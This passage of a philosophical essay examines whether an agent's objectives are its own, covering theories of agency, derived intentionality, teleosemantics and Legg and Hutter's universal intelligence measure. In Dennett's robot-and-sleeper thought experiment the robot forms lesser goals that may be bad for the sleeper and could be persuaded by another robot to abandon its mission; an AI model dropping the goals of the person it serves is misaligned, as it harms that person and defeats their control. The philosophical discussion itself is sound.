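In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde trace an agent's standards to how a living thing is organised. They require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, to be an active source of what it does there, and to regulate its activity by a *norm* that it generates itself. In simple cases, they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably.

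They test these conditions on several cases. A gas in a container doesn't make its own boundary, because the container sets its limits. A cell that passively takes in water makes its own boundary but isn't acting. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth satisfies a norm that comes from the kitten's own body, but the cat produces it. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but no norm governs them. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all the conditions.

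The requirement to be an active source is harder to state than it looks. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way, and gravity does most of the work in both cases. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each affects the other, so in simplified form

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

These equations treat the two sides alike. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore add a third, which holds only at certain times:

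Δp = H(S)

Here p stands for some of the conditions under which the system and its environment interact. The diver's muscles change p when they take her from standing on rock to falling through air. When someone slips, their muscles don't cause this change. The paper describes this treatment as incomplete.

Their account of norms starts from the possibility of failure. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the laws of physics, a bacterium can fail to get what it needs, because it exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself. They define a system as a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other in the network, makes at least one other possible, and would tend to run down if cut off from the rest. The network's norms come from the conditions it needs to continue, so they don't need a designer to impose them or an observer to apply them. The system is an agent when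 it changes how it interacts with its environment in a way that helps maintain some of its own processes. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, extends this kind of account from the simplest cells to humans, and argues that purposive systems require the concepts of norms, intentions and reasons.

None of the greenhouse heaters meets the definition, because a heater can sit in a cupboard for years without harm. But the engineer could build one with a battery that fails if it freezes. The battery would power the burner and the burner would keep the battery warm, so each would depend on the other. In this theory, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so we can't exclude this heater merely because it isn't alive. A defender might say that its parts don't depend on one another thoroughly enough, since the casing and wires would last without this activity. Even if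 the heater qualifies, the only goal it gains is to keep its battery warm, and saving the crop is still the grower's goal.

Human goals pose the opposite difficulty, because many of them have little to do with staying alive. A woman on hunger strike clearly has an objective of her own, and pursuing it may kill her. Barandiaran and colleagues can account for her objective because they allow norms that belong to psychological or cultural networks as well as to the body's chemistry. Her refusal to eat might sustain a set of convictions and habits even as it destroys her body. But almost any settled aim helps sustain some habit, so this answer makes the theory much less demanding than it was for the bacterium.

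Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, takes up the idea that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. He proposes a mathematical definition of an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. This fits organisms, though he notes that it also fits soap bubbles. He then defines action and perception for such entities, but does not yet define the pursuit of goals, which matters most to the question of whether an agent's objectives are its own.

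### Whose intelligence it is

Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, starts from a similar view of life. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) An organism's chief product is itself, and because it depends on its environment to survive, what happens there matters to it. We can train a dog with food because the dog already wants food, but losing 100 points makes no difference to the heater. Bruiger infers that if an AI is not an artificial organism, its intelligence is "not actually its own but that of its creators". He holds that the goals people loosely describe as programmed into a machine are the programmer's.

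Even if a machine's goals belong to someone else, its intelligence might still be its own, unless we define intelligence in a way that rules this out. Someone who plays chess badly can write a program that beats her every time. The goal of winning is hers, but the skill in choosing moves can't be, or she would play as well as the program. Bruiger would describe this as automating a skill to serve human goals more effectively, as tools have always done. But a crane also serves its builder's goals, and we don't attribute its strength to the builder.

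Bruiger proposes that intelligence in biology is the ability to survive, which makes every living thing intelligent by definition. This definition explains why the objective has to belong to the organism, but it makes it hard to say why a crow is more intelligent than a bacterium, since both have survived.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, defends the stronger claim that no purely algorithmic system could have goals of its own. Jaeger argues that any organism's primary goal is to keep making itself, and that nobody gave it this goal. Pursuing it doesn't require thoughts or intentions, so even a bacterium has goals. Jaeger allows that an algorithm may select among tasks without human help, but a person ultimately provides its objectives, its data and the environment it runs in. The same is true of a *large language model*, a network trained to predict text,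 even though its task may be as general as finding patterns in language to complete phrases. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

Much depends on the word "ultimately", because Jaeger agrees that natural selection often produces the behaviour by which organisms survive, so a bacterium's way of finding food also has an origin outside the bacterium. He would presumably answer that selection explains how the bacterium pursues its goal, but that the goal itself comes from the bacterium making itself. His argument would then depend on the fact that the bacterium makes itself rather than on where its goal came from.

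We can still ask why self-manufacture should produce a goal. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns, but it doesn't seem to want anything. The usual answer is that a flame doesn't regulate itself, as a bacterium does when it turns towards food. But regulation alone isn't enough, since a thermostat regulates too. Jaeger and Barandiaran and colleagues require both self-manufacture and regulation. This may be right, since a combination can have properties that its parts lack, but it needs more argument than a comparison of organisms with machines can give.

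### Purposes that nobody gave the agent

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, challenge this emphasis on life, though they aren't replying to Jaeger. They hold that every autonomous system starts with goals that a designer set for it, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature". A single-celled organism regulates itself, but its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is, not on anything it has learned as an individual. Survival is therefore no more the organism's own goal than prediction is a language model's. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil ask instead whether a system develops further goals while pursuing the ones it was given.

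In their model, what an agent does depends on what it has learned and achieved, how it can interact with the world, and its surroundings. Its actions and goals change all of these in turn. Each individual follows its own path, so someone who knows the kind of agent can predict roughly what it will do, but never completely. A capuchin monkey, for example, begins with the goal of finding food. It learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then start on objects it has never seen another monkey try. Some octopuses have learned that they catch more when they hunt with certain fish, and might start looking for those fish before they hunt.

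These examples differ in a way that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't emphasize. The octopus looks for fish because they help it catch prey, so finding fish is like a lesser goal in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's theory, which only serves the overall one. A forecasting heater that could order its own fuel would have lesser goals too. The monkey is a better example if it goes on cracking things open when there is no food in them. A stricter test would be whether an agent keeps its new goal after it stops serving the old one, as someone who takes up running to lose weight may go on running for pleasure.

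Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply their test to AI systems of 2023. One was a simulated town in which a language model controlled each inhabitant. Each inhabitant started with a paragraph about its job, character and relationships, then stored what happened to it and used those memories to plan its day. The researchers prompted one of them, Isabella Rodriguez, to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, and those who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these inhabitants fit their model within the simulation, although the researchers who built them denied that they were genuine agents.

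They contrasted the townspeople with Coscientist, which could search the web, run code and direct laboratory equipment to carry out a real chemical reaction, but lost its memory after each experiment and couldn't add to its four tools. They concluded that language models were not yet agents, but that one might be if it combined the townspeople's memory with Coscientist's access to the world and could add to its own tools. They expected such systems to appear soon, perhaps before their paper was published. Whether any trained network has goals that its designers didn't give it is an empirical question.

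The two approaches differ most clearly on the bacterium. Jaeger, like Barandiaran and colleagues, considers it a clear case of something with its own goals, while van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that it has only the goals of its kind. Their positions would be reversed for a long-running program that kept forming new aims but had nothing like a metabolism. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would say that it had its own goals, and the others would deny it.

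Part of the trouble is that "own" can mean either that an objective matters to the agent or that it originated with the agent. An objective can matter to an agent without originating with it. Nobody invents the wish to eat, but a hungry man's wish to eat is surely his. Developing new purposes may show that an agent is more independent, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that it makes an agent's actions more authentic, but it doesn't seem necessary for having an objective.

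### The goddess and the zygote

If an objective can be mine without originating with me, then perhaps it could be mine even if somebody designed me to have it. To test this, we need a case of someone who has a designer but also an ordinary human brain, body and upbringing. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes one in *Free Will and Luck* (2006).

His story takes place in a deterministic universe, where the state of things at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She calculates that if she assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, in exactly the right way and places it in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie will deliberate rationally, judge that a certain act is best and perform it, which will bring about the event. She does this, and everything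 happens as she calculated.

Mele's argument from this story has two premises. The first is that Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't morally responsible for what he does, because of how his zygote came to exist. The second is that Ernie doesn't differ significantly, in freedom or responsibility, from someone who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe. If both are true, nobody in such a universe acts freely or is responsible for anything. Mele doesn't commit himself to this conclusion, but offers the argument as a challenge to *compatibilists*, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true.

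Some philosophers, including the compatibilist John Martin Fischer, accept the conclusion that Ernie is responsible. If the same zygote had come about in the ordinary way, a compatibilist would hold the resulting man responsible. Fischer sees no reason why somebody's intentions thirty years earlier should change that, since Ernie would still do the same thing for the same reasons.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, also compatibilists, reject the other premise. They argue that Diana's intention is the source of Ernie's act in a way that ordinary past events are not. Roughly, if the circumstances had been different, she would have built the zygote differently to produce the same act, whereas the weather or his parents' genes wouldn't have changed to compensate. An opponent can reply by replacing Diana with a bolt of lightning that happens to assemble the same zygote. If Ernie seems no more responsible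 in that case, Diana's intention wasn't what took his responsibility away.

The argument is about responsibility, and it assumes that Ernie has objectives, since he deliberates and acts on his own judgement. Suppose Diana created him so that he would sell his house, because she wanted it empty so that its garden would run wild, and he sells it to pay for a clinic. The sale serves both of them, but Diana's objective isn't Ernie's, even though it explains why he exists. If the buyer moves in and mows the lawn, Diana has failed but Ernie hasn't. He fails if the clinic never opens, whatever happens to the garden.

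So having one's own objectives doesn't fully explain why we give people credit. Someone who thinks Ernie isn't responsible can refuse to praise him for the clinic and still agree that he wanted it and pursued it intelligently.

The story doesn't show that a heater could have objectives. Ernie has a human brain and a self-maintaining body, and he has spent thirty years learning and taking up new purposes, so he passes all the tests in question apart from having a designer, though he may not pass every version of them easily. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil borrow a definition of authentic actions as ones that don't result from manipulation, and Diana chose the zygote to get this action. But they also say an agent's actions are authentic if they trace back to what it has experienced and learned as an individual, and Ernie's do. They would have to decide which criterion matters more.

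The case of Diana and Ernie undermines one of Bruiger and Jaeger's reasons for denying that machines have goals. Diana arranged Ernie's goal in far more detail than any programmer could, and it is still his, so a machine's goal could be its own even if a programmer put it there. Bruiger and Jaeger therefore have to rely on their other claim, that nothing matters to a machine that doesn't have to keep itself in existence.

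## The view that evolution designed us, so that human objectives are derived too

Diana is imaginary, but Dennett thinks that every human being does have a designer, namely natural selection. The usual way to defend thinking machines, Nanay (2006) observes in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, is to deny that their intentionality is derived. Dennett accepts that it is derived and argues, in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), that ours is derived too. We can set out his argument like this:

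1. What an artefact's internal states mean, and what its goals are, depends on the purposes for which somebody selected it.
2. This remains true however sophisticated the artefact is, even if it learns and makes its own plans.
3. Natural selection designed human beings in the sense that matters here, because it favoured some designs over others for what they did.
4. Human beliefs and goals are therefore derived, in the same way as an artefact's.
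5. Natural selection left no plans that we could consult. So if two accounts of what a human state is for fit its history equally well, no further fact settles what the state means.

Searle would accept the first two steps for anything that merely runs a program. His disagreement with Dennett is therefore about whether natural selection is enough like a designer.

### The coin-tester in Panama

An American soft-drink machine contains a device that tests coins. A quarter puts the device into a state Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q. That counts as a mistake only because people want the device to detect quarters, since nothing in the device itself makes it a detector of quarters alone.

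Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck quarter-balboa coins for Panama from the same stock as US quarters, and the coin detector in an ordinary vending machine can't tell the two apart. Suppose someone installs the detector in a drinks machine in Panama. A quarter-balboa puts it into the same physical state as before, but accepting that coin is now correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. The state therefore means something different, although nothing inside the detector has changed.

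Dennett imagines that the device worked in the United States for ten years before it reached Panama, and he asks when the meaning of its responses changed. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he says that the answer depends on whether someone selected the device for its new job. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it because it can detect quarter-balboas, then its first response there is correct, and its long record in the United States doesn't make that response a mistake out of habit. If it reached Panama by accident, its first response there means nothing, but later responses will mean something once somebody notices that the device is useful and keeps it for that reason.

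Few philosophers would object to any of this, since nobody thinks a coin-tester has beliefs. Dennett chose such a simple device for that reason, as he explained in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993). The disagreement begins when he applies the same rule to a person. Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. We then take him to a planet just like Earth, except that it has schmorses instead of horses. Only a trained biologist with special equipment can tell the two apart. When Jones looks at a schmorse, believers in original intentionality say there is a fact about whether he wrongly believes he sees a horse or rightly believes he sees a schmorse. Dennett says the answer depends on what Jones's state is for, and if this doesn't settle the matter, nothing does. He challenges his opponents to say what fixes the answer in Jones when nothing inside the coin-tester could.

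One possible answer is that Jones is much more complicated. In a letter to Dennett, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1986) compared interpreting a machine with breaking a code. A long coded message with a short key almost never has two solutions that both make sense. McCarthy thought that artefacts with two good interpretations are similarly rare and arise only when the problem has some symmetry, such as two coins having the same size and weight. On this view, a reasonably elaborate robot would have just one good interpretation.

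McCarthy is probably right that complexity removes most of the ambiguity, but some may remain. Dennett imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes. All the glug they have found so far has been methane, but when visitors show them acetylene, they call that glug too. Both gases are hydrocarbons, and the tribe knows no chemistry, so nothing they have done or would do settles whether "glug" means methane or any hydrocarbon gas. The ambiguity remains even though these people are at least as complicated as any robot. McCarthy did allow that an interpretation might leave a minor detail open, and this may be one.

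### The robot and the sleeper

Suppose you want to experience life in the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over four hundred years, and you can't count on distant descendants to provide them. You could put it in a fixed installation on a good site, but the installation couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger. Dennett compares the fixed installation with a plant and the robot with an animal.

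You'll be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans as circumstances change. If other people have the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for energy and water, and work out when cooperating would help. To keep you safe, it will form lesser goals, some of which may take a century to achieve and some of which may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade yours to give up its mission and adopt a different one.

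Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality has to say that the robot merely seems to plan and decide, and that its goals are really its builder's. Dennett replies that our own origins are much the same. According to the biologist Richard Dawkins, our bodies are survival machines for our genes, and they exist because they helped to preserve those genes. So if the robot's goals are only its builder's, ours are only our genes'. But if our goals are really our own, even though natural selection produced us, the robot's could be its own, even though an engineer built it.

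Dennett says that our intentionality is both real and derived. The two are consistent because a goal can come from somebody else and still be one's own, as with Ernie. So our goals and the robot's don't have to belong to whatever they came from.

The dilemma works better as a test of consistency. Anyone who says that the robot has no goals of its own because somebody gave it its goals must explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to humans. Bruiger and Jaeger can still rely on their other reason, that nothing matters to the robot.

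### Functions and mistakes

The argument relies heavily on the idea that a state can be *for* something. Millikan explains this by history, defining a trait's function as whatever earlier versions of the trait did that helped to get them copied. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but our ancestors survived because their hearts pumped, so pumping is the function. A malformed heart that can't pump still has this function because it descends from hearts that pumped, so it can malfunction, like Dretske's doorbell.

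Millikan treats internal states in the same way. A frog may catch and swallow a small lead pellet tossed past it. The signal from its eye was correct if it means "small dark thing moving", but wrong if it means "food". Millikan's account supports "food", since such signals helped the frog's ancestors only when they led to a meal.

We sometimes have to look well beyond an organ to find out what it is for. Many animals, from fish to humans, have special equipment to detect shapes that are symmetrical about a vertical line. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg asked what in nature has such a shape. Plants and landscapes don't, but animals do when they face you. He suggested that animals use this equipment, roughly, to detect when something is looking at them, such as a predator, a rival or a mate.

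This approach also gives Dennett an answer to Dretske, who held that only learning can give a state a meaning of its own. Natural selection is also a process of trial and error, though it takes many generations. If 200 nights of lost crops can make a trained heater's state mean frost, then thousands of generations of lizards freezing to death could presumably do the same for a lizard's state on its first autumn evening.

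But something can have a function without having an objective. A heart's function is to pump blood, but it doesn't want to. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its competitors for food, but it surely has no idea why. Dennett says there is a reason for what the cuckoo does, and that we still have to find out how far the reason is the cuckoo's own. A person's wish to visit Mars is harder to explain, because no ancestor had this wish and left more children as a result.

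Millikan explains how something new can have a function. A chameleon may turn a pattern of colours that no chameleon has shown before. The pattern has no history, but the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the animal to its background, so the new pattern has the function of matching this background. Similarly, a new wish could get its function from an old mechanism for forming wishes. This may explain how we can have wishes about Mars, but it doesn't show that natural selection, or anything else, had such a wish before we did.

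### A designer without foresight

Natural selection, unlike an engineer designing a heater, doesn't want anything or compare options before building. If it chose the lizard's digging for a purpose only in a figurative sense, then literal human purposes would derive from metaphorical ones. Dennett raises this difficulty himself and admits that genes seem a perfect example of things we treat only *as if* they had intentions.

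He answers that natural selection can be sensitive to reasons without representing them. Better pumps spread for a reason, and that reason had its effect long before anyone could state it. He also argues that purposes can't derive from earlier purposes forever. They must eventually come from a source that has nothing in mind, and natural selection is the right sort of thing to be that source.

In his 1993 reply to critics, Dennett adds that engineers differ from natural selection only in degree. Some engineers are dull and adopt whatever solution occurs to them, much as natural selection preserves whatever useful variation arises. Even brilliant engineers miss things, and nobody responds perfectly to every reason.

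This is a plausible account of how good designs arise, but a less plausible one of who wants them. Even the dullest engineer wants the crop to survive, and nothing in natural selection corresponds to that desire. In the robot story, the sleeper also both designed the robot and benefits from it, whereas in evolution, as Dennett acknowledges, natural selection does the designing and the genes benefit. Neither wants anything the way the sleeper wants to reach 2401.

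Dennett's point about the regress might support his opponents. Anyone who rejects a divine creator should agree that goals arose from something that had none. The first animals with goals then had goals that nothing had before them, and we could reasonably call those goals original. Dennett says that if anything deserves to be called original, it is the intentionality of natural selection. But if that intentionality is a metaphor, the animals' goals had nothing to derive from in the way a road sign's meaning derives from what we mean by it.

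Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa also defend original intentionality, in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006). They find four claims in a companion essay by Dennett: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two kinds, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The third claim also conflicts with the first two, because humans couldn't have one kind and lack the other if there were no distinction between them.

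Adams and Aizawa hold that street signs and languages get their meaning from people's thoughts, and that thoughts don't get theirs from anything else that has meaning. They argue that if language came first and gave thoughts their content, language would have non-derived content, which Dennett says can't exist. They allow that humans may be born with some representations, but deny that these are representations for the genes, because genes don't use them.

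This is a good reply to one of Dennett's comparisons. He says a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper, and each gets its meaning from its role in a larger set of purposes. The word "milk" on the paper helps a shopper who wants milk. The list in the head also helps the shopper, but no one uses the shopper as the shopper uses the paper. So even if natural selection helps explain the list in the head, it doesn't do so in the way the shopper explains the list on paper.

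In *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Menary (2010) doubts that the distinction between derived and underived representations matters for cognition. He points out that Adams and Aizawa concede that both have the same kind of content and differ only in how they get it. If so, the 0.3 in the forecasting heater and the 0.3 in a gardener's head could be equally useful for deciding whether to heat the greenhouse. We could then agree about how well the heater and the gardener use the content even if we disagree about where it came from.

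### Whether selection explains our traits

Dennett's comparison also seems to require that natural selection explain why we have the minds we have. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, argues that selection can't explain why an individual has its traits, because it only eliminates and never creates. Suppose a lizard has a new mutation that makes her dig at dusk, and her brother, who lacks it, freezes to death. If she later has a daughter who also digs, the daughter does so because the mutation arose in her mother and she inherited it, which would have happened even if her uncle had lived.

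Sober compares selection to a school that admits only children who can read. The rule explains why every child in the classroom can read, but not why any particular child can, which depends on lessons and parents. Similarly, natural selection can explain why most lizards dig without explaining why any particular lizard does.

The philosopher Karen Neander accepts this for a single round of elimination, but not for *cumulative* selection, in which each change builds on earlier ones. Suppose that sharp eyesight requires mutation A and then mutation B. B occurs in one birth in a million, and the species has a million births in each generation. If only ten newborns in each generation carry A, B will appear in a carrier about once in 100,000 generations. If selection has spread A to every newborn, B will appear in a carrier about once a generation. By eliminating animals without A, selection makes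 it far more likely that some animal will have both mutations.

Sober could accept the arithmetic and say that it only explains why there are any sharp-eyed animals. If we take a particular animal and its parents as given, mutation and inheritance still seem to explain its eyesight. The two sides disagree partly about whether we should take the animal and its parents as given.

Nanay thinks that Neander's side looks rather weak, and that Dennett is therefore relying on a very controversial claim. He sees a threat to Dennett in Sober's claim that selection never creates anything, but not in everything Sober says. Even if selection explains only why humans in general have intentionality, and not why you or I do, that would be enough for Dennett.

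But the coin-tester example suggests that Dennett can accept this claim too. The franchise-holder in Panama didn't build or alter the device. He only chose it over others, so his choice doesn't explain why it has its mechanism, but it still determines what the device is now for. Nanay could reply that the franchise-holder wanted a device that could detect quarter-balboas, whereas natural selection wants nothing. That is a serious difference, but it is the old objection about foresight, which would be just as serious if Sober were wrong.

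### Telling traits apart

Nanay has another argument against Dennett, which doesn't depend on Sober. He argues that even if natural selection partly explains human intentionality, it doesn't follow that our intentionality is derived. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour derives from his care. He thinks that calling a computer's intentionality derived makes the stronger claim that the programmer's work is sufficient to explain it.

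The programmer's work explains what the computer is supposed to do, but it can't fully explain what the computer does, because that also depends on the electricity supply. Similarly, a corkscrew's function is to open bottles because somebody designed it to do that, even if nobody ever uses it. A mass-produced corkscrew has this function because it belongs to a type that somebody designed to open bottles.

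The explanation for a heart has to be similar: selection favoured earlier hearts because they pumped, and this is another heart. But what makes it a heart? Nanay considers three answers. The first is that its function is to pump, but this assumes the function we wanted to explain. The second is its shape, but fish and human hearts have different numbers of chambers, and a badly malformed heart is still a heart.

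The remaining answer is that hearts belong to one family because their genes are copies of the same earlier genes. But by that test an eagle's wing is the same type of trait as the foreleg of the ancient amphibian it descends from. We could count only recent ancestors, but then we would have to say how recent. The eagle's eye and the amphibian's eye are just as far apart in time, yet they are the same type of trait. The difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for seeing but stopped favouring forelimbs for walking. Nanay concludes that we need function to decide which ancestors count, so the explanation is circular again.

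We may be able to escape this circle by tracing the copying back from this particular organ and asking what its recent predecessors did that helped their owners survive and reproduce, without first deciding whether it is a heart. They pumped blood, and this fact about the past doesn't presuppose a function for the present organ. Which predecessors are recent enough will sometimes be vague, for example when a limb is halfway between a leg and a wing. Dennett can accept this vagueness because he doesn't think that every trait has one definite function. He says much the same about the panda's "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone that pandas now use as a thumb.

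In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, Fodor argues that it makes no sense to say selection favoured a trait for one effect rather than another when the two always occur together. Every heart that pumped also thumped, so pumping and thumping spread together. An engineer could have wanted a pump and merely put up with the noise. Natural selection has no mind to make that distinction, so Fodor thinks nothing makes it true that selection favoured hearts for pumping rather than for thumping.

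The usual reply is that a heart's pumping and its thumping can be separated by what they cause, without a mind. If a surgeon replaced an animal's heart with a silent pump, the animal could live, but it would die with a device that thumped and didn't pump. Sober illustrates this with a toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. If only the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Fodor objects that natural selection can't respond to what would have happened in cases that never arose, such as silent hearts. Selection doesn't have to, because in the hearts that did exist, pumping kept animals alive and thumping didn't.

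This reply works for hearts but less well for the frog. The frog's signal occurs because something is small, dark and moving, and it helps the frog because that thing is food. Both properties contribute to the frog's survival, so we can't determine from the causes alone which one the signal is about. Millikan has a reason to choose food, while Dennett accepts that in some such cases there is no fact of the matter.

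### The organism and "Mother Nature"

Dennett often writes about what "Mother Nature" had in mind, which treats *natural selection* as if it were an agent. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes this from treating an *organism* as if it were an agent, since the two are easily confused. Wilson's review of the book gives the example of a cactus. If we treat the cactus as the agent, its goal is to survive and its spines are its strategy against animals that would eat it. If we treat natural selection as the agent, "Mother Nature" gave the cactus its spines to protect it.

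Okasha thinks the first way of talking is often justified, since a cactus has traits that spread because they helped cacti survive and reproduce, but he thinks treating natural selection as an agent often leads to confusion. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that it probably does more harm than good, because it encourages people to think that selection itself aims at something. The philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended treating selection as an agent.

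One reason for caution is that natural selection doesn't always increase fitness as far as it could. Okasha argues that there is no general theoretical reason to expect it to. In places with malaria, for example, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene tend to be better off than others, because people with no copies have less protection against malaria and people with two have sickle-cell disease. But when two people with one copy each have children, on average half of the children have one copy, a quarter have none and a quarter have two. A designer who could choose everybody's genes would give each person one copy, but natural selection can't produce that result while people inherit genes in this way.

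Okasha also says that we can treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. He calls this condition *unity of purpose*. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria stop the plant from making pollen. These genes are usually inherited through seeds and not through pollen, so they can spread even if the plant as a whole does worse. Okasha says that this male sterility can't be the plant's goal but could be the goal of those genes. Wilson replies that unity comes in degrees, and that we could equally well describe the plant as tolerating what its genes do. He adds that human agents are often disunited too.

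This makes it harder to say that our goals are those of our genes, because different genes in one body can benefit from different results. It also shows that Dennett's argument is most vulnerable where its robot comparison likens natural selection to the engineer. Okasha finds that way of speaking less reliable than treating the organism as the agent. The latter attributes the goal only to the organism, but it doesn't show that the organism has thoughts or wishes, since it also applies to cacti.

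### What this means for a definition of intelligence

If Dennett is right that human objectives are derived, then a definition of intelligence can't require original objectives, because it would exclude all humans, whom it was meant to cover first. The definition would have to count objectives that an agent got from a designer as the agent's objectives. We then couldn't deny that the forecasting heater is intelligent merely because its objective came from a grower, though we might still deny it on the grounds that the heater has no objectives at all.

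We shouldn't measure people's intelligence by their fitness. Suppose a couple decide that they don't want children, choose reliable contraception, and have the life they planned. Their plan lowers their expected reproductive success, but hardly anyone would call it unintelligent for that reason. We should judge the plan by the couple's wishes, even if natural selection helped to produce those wishes. Likewise, we should judge the robot by whatever it now pursues, if anything, even if another robot has persuaded it to abandon the sleeper, who would understandably prefer to judge it by whether the capsule is safe.

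If natural selection isn't enough like a designer, then humans can have original objectives even if machines can't. A definition of intelligence could then require original objectives and exclude such machines, or it could include them by asking how well an entity serves an objective, wherever the objective came from. The better choice depends on what we want the definition for. If Dennett's argument fails, that wouldn't settle whether machines have goals, since he would only have failed to show that we are in the same position as they are. Nanay says his objections don't show that computers can't think, or that their intentionality differs from ours.

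Natural selection is a poor candidate for the source of a person's expectations, whoever is right about objectives. It doesn't compare predicted outcomes, because its effects depend on which animals have actually survived and bred. The sleeper can't compare the robot's options in the year 2250 either. Dennett says the builder has to hand over detailed control to the robot, which must then weigh risks and make plans for itself. So even if an agent's objective comes entirely from a designer, the agent may still have to do much of the expecting and choosing.

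## The view that the location is set by whoever measures or describes the agent

Perhaps there is no one right way to score the sleeper's robot. Someone might go further and say that objectives, expectations and choices have no location until we decide what we want to know. Whoever measures the agent picks a goal and scores the agent on it, while whoever describes the agent decides where it ends and its surroundings begin, and whether to mention goals at all. One could accept this view about measuring but reject it about describing, since a teacher can set an exam without determining what the pupils want.

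### A score over every environment

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) summarizes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and turns that summary into a numerical measure. The measure requires a way to give any agent a goal. We can tell a person what to aim for, but we have to train a rat by feeding it when it does what we want. Legg and Hutter use rewards for every agent. At each step the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns reward.

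In one example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, a player who always guesses 1 wins half the time, and one who always guesses 0 or always guesses 2 wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change their guess.

The score of an agent π is

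Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent π is any rule, possibly a random one, for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in the environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

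The weights express *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter use another game to explain why they need it. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will say yes every time. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note, and a dim player who has noticed no pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because intelligence means taking the actions that "we would expect" to succeed.

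The "we" in that phrase indicates who does the expecting. The agent may have sensible beliefs, absurd ones or none. The formula gives more weight to a game that keeps paying than to a similar game with a trap at the thirteenth note, because describing the trap takes a longer program. So the probabilities that determine the score are in these weights, which the measurer supplies.

The measurer also supplies the objective, and the designer's objective may not matter much. Legg and Hutter note that the chess computer Deep Blue would have a very low score on their measure, because it can only play chess. A simple program that remembers which actions led to reward would do better. Deep Blue's designers got the chess player they wanted, but chess adds little to the score because it is only one of infinitely many environments, and not an especially simple one. The score doesn't depend on reproduction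 either. Legg and Hutter remark that if we judged intelligence by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

The formula doesn't specify where the choice is made. A gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it scored well, and Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. Their measure has much the same form as bounded optimality, with rewards in place of the designer's performance measure and simplicity in place of the designer's probabilities. But Russell and Subramanian wanted the best program for a particular machine, whereas Legg and Hutter ignore how much computing an agent uses.

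### Two agents and two environments

Suppose there are only two environments, and their shortest programs are 1 bit and 2 bits long. Their weights are then 0.5 and 0.25. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, while agent B expects 0.5 and 0.9. Their scores are

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.475

B: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475

The two agents are equally intelligent by this measure. However, the length of a program depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. On another reference machine, the first environment might need 2 bits and the second only 1. The weights would then swap, and A would score 0.275 and B 0.575. B would be more than twice as intelligent as A, though neither agent had changed.

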